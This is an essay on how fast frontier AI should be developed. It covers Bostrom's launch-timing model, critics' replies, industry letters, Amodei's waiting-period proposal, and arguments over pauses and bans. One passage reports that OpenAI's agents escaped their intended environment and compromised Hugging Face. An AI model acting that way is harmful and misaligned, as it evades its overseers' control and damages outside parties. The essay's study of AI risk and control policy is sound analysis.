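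The model assumes that only surviving to a successful launch counts, so the years before launch have no value and success is worth the same whenever it comes. This is reasonable for the 2003 argument, where a few decades hardly matter. It also makes little difference for the average person, because Bostrom's fuller formula, which counts the years before launch, gives a recommended wait of only three or four months on the same figures.

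The background hazard can also change. If existing AI systems and other new weapons raised it to 1% a year, the best wait would fall from 30 years to eight.

### Objections to the surgery comparison

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Häggström accuses Bostrom of giving himself deniability. Bostrom says explicitly that his paper leaves out future generations and that its models do not by themselves support any policy. But the paper's memorable lines favour haste, and Häggström fears that policymakers will remember those and forget the qualifications. He holds Bostrom responsible for choosing to publish this analysis first and leave future generations for later.

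He also doubts that the models describe what living people want. Suppose ordinary people were asked what risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept for the chance to live to 1,000. He expects that most would find the question crazy, and that few would answer 95% or even 1%. He thinks that building superintelligence should require the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, and complains that Bostrom never mentions consent. This is a serious gap in the surgery comparison, because a surgeon needs the patient's consent.

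Bostrom has answered similar complaints from other readers. He doesn't think only existing people's interests matter, but he wants to work out what follows from those interests as one part of a more complicated view. He points out that his earlier papers did the same for a view that counts all possible people equally, which is even further from how governments make decisions, since they spend far more on present citizens than on distant generations. He also replies that although caring about your children is a reason to wait, caring about your elderly parents is a reason to hurry.

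One critic responded that people can care less about future generations without being indifferent to human extinction. In the simple model, someone who considered only their own chance of seeing a successful launch would launch immediately, but someone who gave equal weight to humanity's chance of getting one would wait about six years.

Another objection is that some outcomes are worse than death. If a few powerful people had AI that obeyed only them, they might keep everyone else in permanent servitude, and a model that measures failure in lost years of life would not count this harm.

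Some readers also wanted more attention to other ways of living longer. Bostrom agrees that better medicine would be a reason to wait. If people became confident that ageing would slow by 90% within five years, he thinks it might make sense to wait 50 years to launch AGI, since most people could expect to still be alive then. But he treats such a breakthrough as a variation on his main results and doesn't estimate how likely it is.

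### A letter asking for brakes

These models assume that somebody can choose the date, but at present nobody can. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter about this problem, *Pacing the Frontier*. Fortune (2026) reports that they say the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" and ask the American government to support an international effort to develop these tools. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that the letter does not call for a stop or a pause.

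The letter would therefore not change the speed of AI or of safety research for now, so even someone who thinks it is too early to slow down could sign it. Its value depends on a relative-rate claim, that the tools will be ready by the time people want to use them. In the simple model, the ability to wait 30 years raises civilisation's chance of success by 16 percentage points. If there were only an even chance of having the tools in time, the expected gain would be half that.

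The signatories want governments involved because a company that slows down alone falls behind its rivals while frontier development continues. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes this as a growing consensus in the industry.

By September some were arguing that labs would soon need to slow down. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). The month before, OpenAI's agents had escaped from their intended environment and compromised Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and the company had paused parts of its frontier development. The incident is good evidence that OpenAI's controls were inadequate at the time, but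 much weaker evidence that controls are improving more slowly than the models, which Pachocki's claim also requires.

### Amodei's waiting period

The same month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that risk prevention can keep up. He hoped this might gain a year or two before AI reached critical capabilities. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposed legislation based on five principles, including outside testing and a limit on how fast AI can be used to improve AI. Amodei rejected a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first.

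The speed limit is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days during which a company could not use a significantly stronger new model to improve the capabilities of later ones. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. It has also delayed a training run (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

The wait is meant to weaken the feedback by which each model speeds up work on the next. Research continues during the wait because the company can still use its previous model. Suppose the new model would make research 25% faster. Work that would take eight months with the new model takes ten with the old one, so the company loses two months, and the loss carries over to the model after that.

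In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the AI Futures Project's takeoff model to estimate the total delay. The table combines their estimates with an assumed 20% launch risk to show how much risk each delay would remove at two rates of safety progress.

| Measure | Delay to superintelligence | Risk removed if risk falls 10% a year | Risk removed if risk halves every year |
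|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | 37 days | 0.2 points | 1.4 points |
| 60-day wait | 126 days | 0.7 points | 4.3 points |
| The lower end of Amodei's hope | 1 year | 1.9 points | 10 points |
| The upper end | 2 years | 3.6 points | 15 points |

Reducing the chance of killing everyone by even 0.7 percentage points would be well worth a four-month delay. But Gould and Bostock are right that the proposal falls well short of the year or two that Amodei wanted. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reaches similar figures. He expects a wait of 60 to 90 days to delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project and, like Gould and Bostock, used its model, so his figures do not independently confirm theirs. He estimates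 that Anthropic's six-week delay of a training run, during which other research continued, will hold back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

The table may understate the benefit of delay because it treats every day as equally useful. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) describes a waiting period for testing a new model. The developer would file a digital fingerprint of the model with an auditor, and for a fixed number of days could then use the model only for safety testing. This would guarantee testers time to look for faults before the model helped build its successor. How much this helps depends on whether the developer would hold the model back if testers found a fault.

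Häggström thinks the plan is hopelessly weak. He had compared Amodei's September essay to driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog and proposing to slow from 90 kilometres an hour to 50, when the only sensible thing is to stop. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he revises the proposed speed from 50 to 85. The comparison fairly represents the size of the change, but a car in fog has a safe speed, at which the driver can stop within the distance they can see. Whether AI development has a safe speed depends on how early dangerous faults become apparent. If they don't become apparent until it is too late, Häggström is right that slowing down is not enough.

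Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, denies that anything about the future of AI is inevitable and objects to leaving the pace to an industry that profits from it. He notes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed to slow it. This is a good reason to have somebody else enforce the proposal, though it doesn't show that the proposal is wrong.

### How long safety needs, and how long rivals allow

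Lifland supports the waiting period but thinks making the risk very small will take many years. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, he would resume development as slowly as the United States could without losing.

Much of his disagreement with Amodei is about how productive safety research is. Reducing a 20% risk to 1% takes about 30 years if the risk falls by a tenth each year, but a little over four if it halves each year. They also disagree about whether a deal with China is likely enough to plan around.

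*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* considers a regulator who promises both to keep the monthly risk below a ceiling and to delay no milestone by more than a year, roughly how long a rival would need to catch up with a leader that stopped. In its scenario, the final model would be 57 times too dangerous without further safety work, so researchers have to halve the danger almost six times. If each halving takes 2.9 months with all computing power devoted to safety, they need about 17 months. The regulator can allow 30 months, the 18 that development takes at full speed plus 12 of delay. But if safety research were half as productive, researchers would need 34 months, and no policy could keep both promises.

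If research is productive enough, the paper's solution is to do the safety work first and then repeat the original development path. Because the stock of chips keeps growing during the pause, a lab that starts a year late can follow the same path with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and spend much of the rest on safety. Even at the lowest productivity for which this plan keeps both promises, the chance of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed. These figures come from the AI Futures Project's judgments, not measurements.

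### Is time worth more later?

Bostrom would put the pause after AGI exists, while this plan puts it before the most dangerous development begins. The choice depends on when safety researchers learn most. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, which tries to reconstruct OpenAI's strategy, gives the case that they learn most during takeoff, when they can experiment on very powerful systems. Governments can also respond then to dangers they can see, and the public has time to adapt. So it might make sense to reach takeoff sooner if this made takeoff last longer.

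A commenter on that essay guesses that a six-month pause now would shorten takeoff by about three months, because chips would keep improving during the pause and make later progress faster. On that guess, the pause is worthwhile only if a month during takeoff is worth less than two months now. Another commenter thinks a month during takeoff is worth ten times as much for alignment as a month now, in which case the pause would gain six months and lose the equivalent of thirty of today's months.

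However, moving faster now doesn't guarantee a slow takeoff later. As a third commenter objects, the speed of takeoff depends mostly on the technology, and companies can't simply choose it. Moving faster therefore gives up early time for certain, in the hope of gaining time later.

When people first made this argument, takeoff seemed some years away, so it was a reason to keep going. But if the acceleration METR measured at Anthropic is the start of takeoff, the valuable time has already begun, and the same argument is now a reason to prolong it. Amodei's waiting period would do that on a small scale.

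### What a pause stores up

A common objection to a pause is that it only postpones progress and then releases it all at once. If a pause bans training larger models but companies keep buying chips and improving their methods, they will be able to make a much bigger jump when it ends. This unused capacity is called an overhang. If computing power grows fourfold a year, then after a two-year pause companies could train a model with 16 times as much computing power as the last one. Without the pause, they would have trained a model in between and could have learned from it.

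This is a strong objection to a pause that ends suddenly. It is much weaker if the limits are lifted gradually, for example by allowing one fourfold increase and then another, with time to test each model. A lab that does its safety work first and then follows the original path also avoids the jump, although it has the chips to make it. The danger is that somebody breaks the agreement while the overhang is large. Limiting chip production would reduce the overhang, but better methods would still accumulate if research continued.

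The design of a waiting period matters for the same reason. annawang would let developers continue training during the wait and restrict only what they do with the new model, because delaying training would leave better methods unused.

Bostrom lists many other ways a pause could go wrong. Development might move to secret military projects or less careful countries. A pause that came too early might seem pointless and make people less willing to accept one when it would help. He thinks the safest kind is one where a leading company uses up its own lead, because such a pause ends when a rival catches up. But a company with a lead of a few months could pause for only a few months, far less than Lifland thinks safety needs.

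### A ban

Some people want to stop the development of superintelligence. In 2025 more than 50,000 people signed a Future of Life Institute letter calling for a moratorium, according to the AI Safety Newsletter. Yudkowsky and Soares propose a treaty with no end date, though Bostrom observes that they seem to want superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay.

A ban would hold back capability more than any other proposal, but it might also slow safety research, because researchers would have no stronger systems to study. In the simple model with a 20% launch risk and a 0.1% background hazard, a 30-year ban raises civilisation's chance of success from 80% to 96% if safety progress continues at 10% a year. If progress drops to 1% a year, the same ban raises the chance only to 83%, and no ban, however long, raises it above 84%. If progress drops below 0.4% a year, any ban makes success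 less likely.

These results are very different for someone as pessimistic as Yudkowsky. If the launch risk is 95% today, launching now gives humanity a 5% chance of survival. Even with safety progress of only 1% a year, a ban of about 235 years would raise that to 72%. Probably nobody alive today would benefit from a ban that long unless medicine improved enormously without superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest speeding up safety research by creating a team of genetically engineered geniuses.
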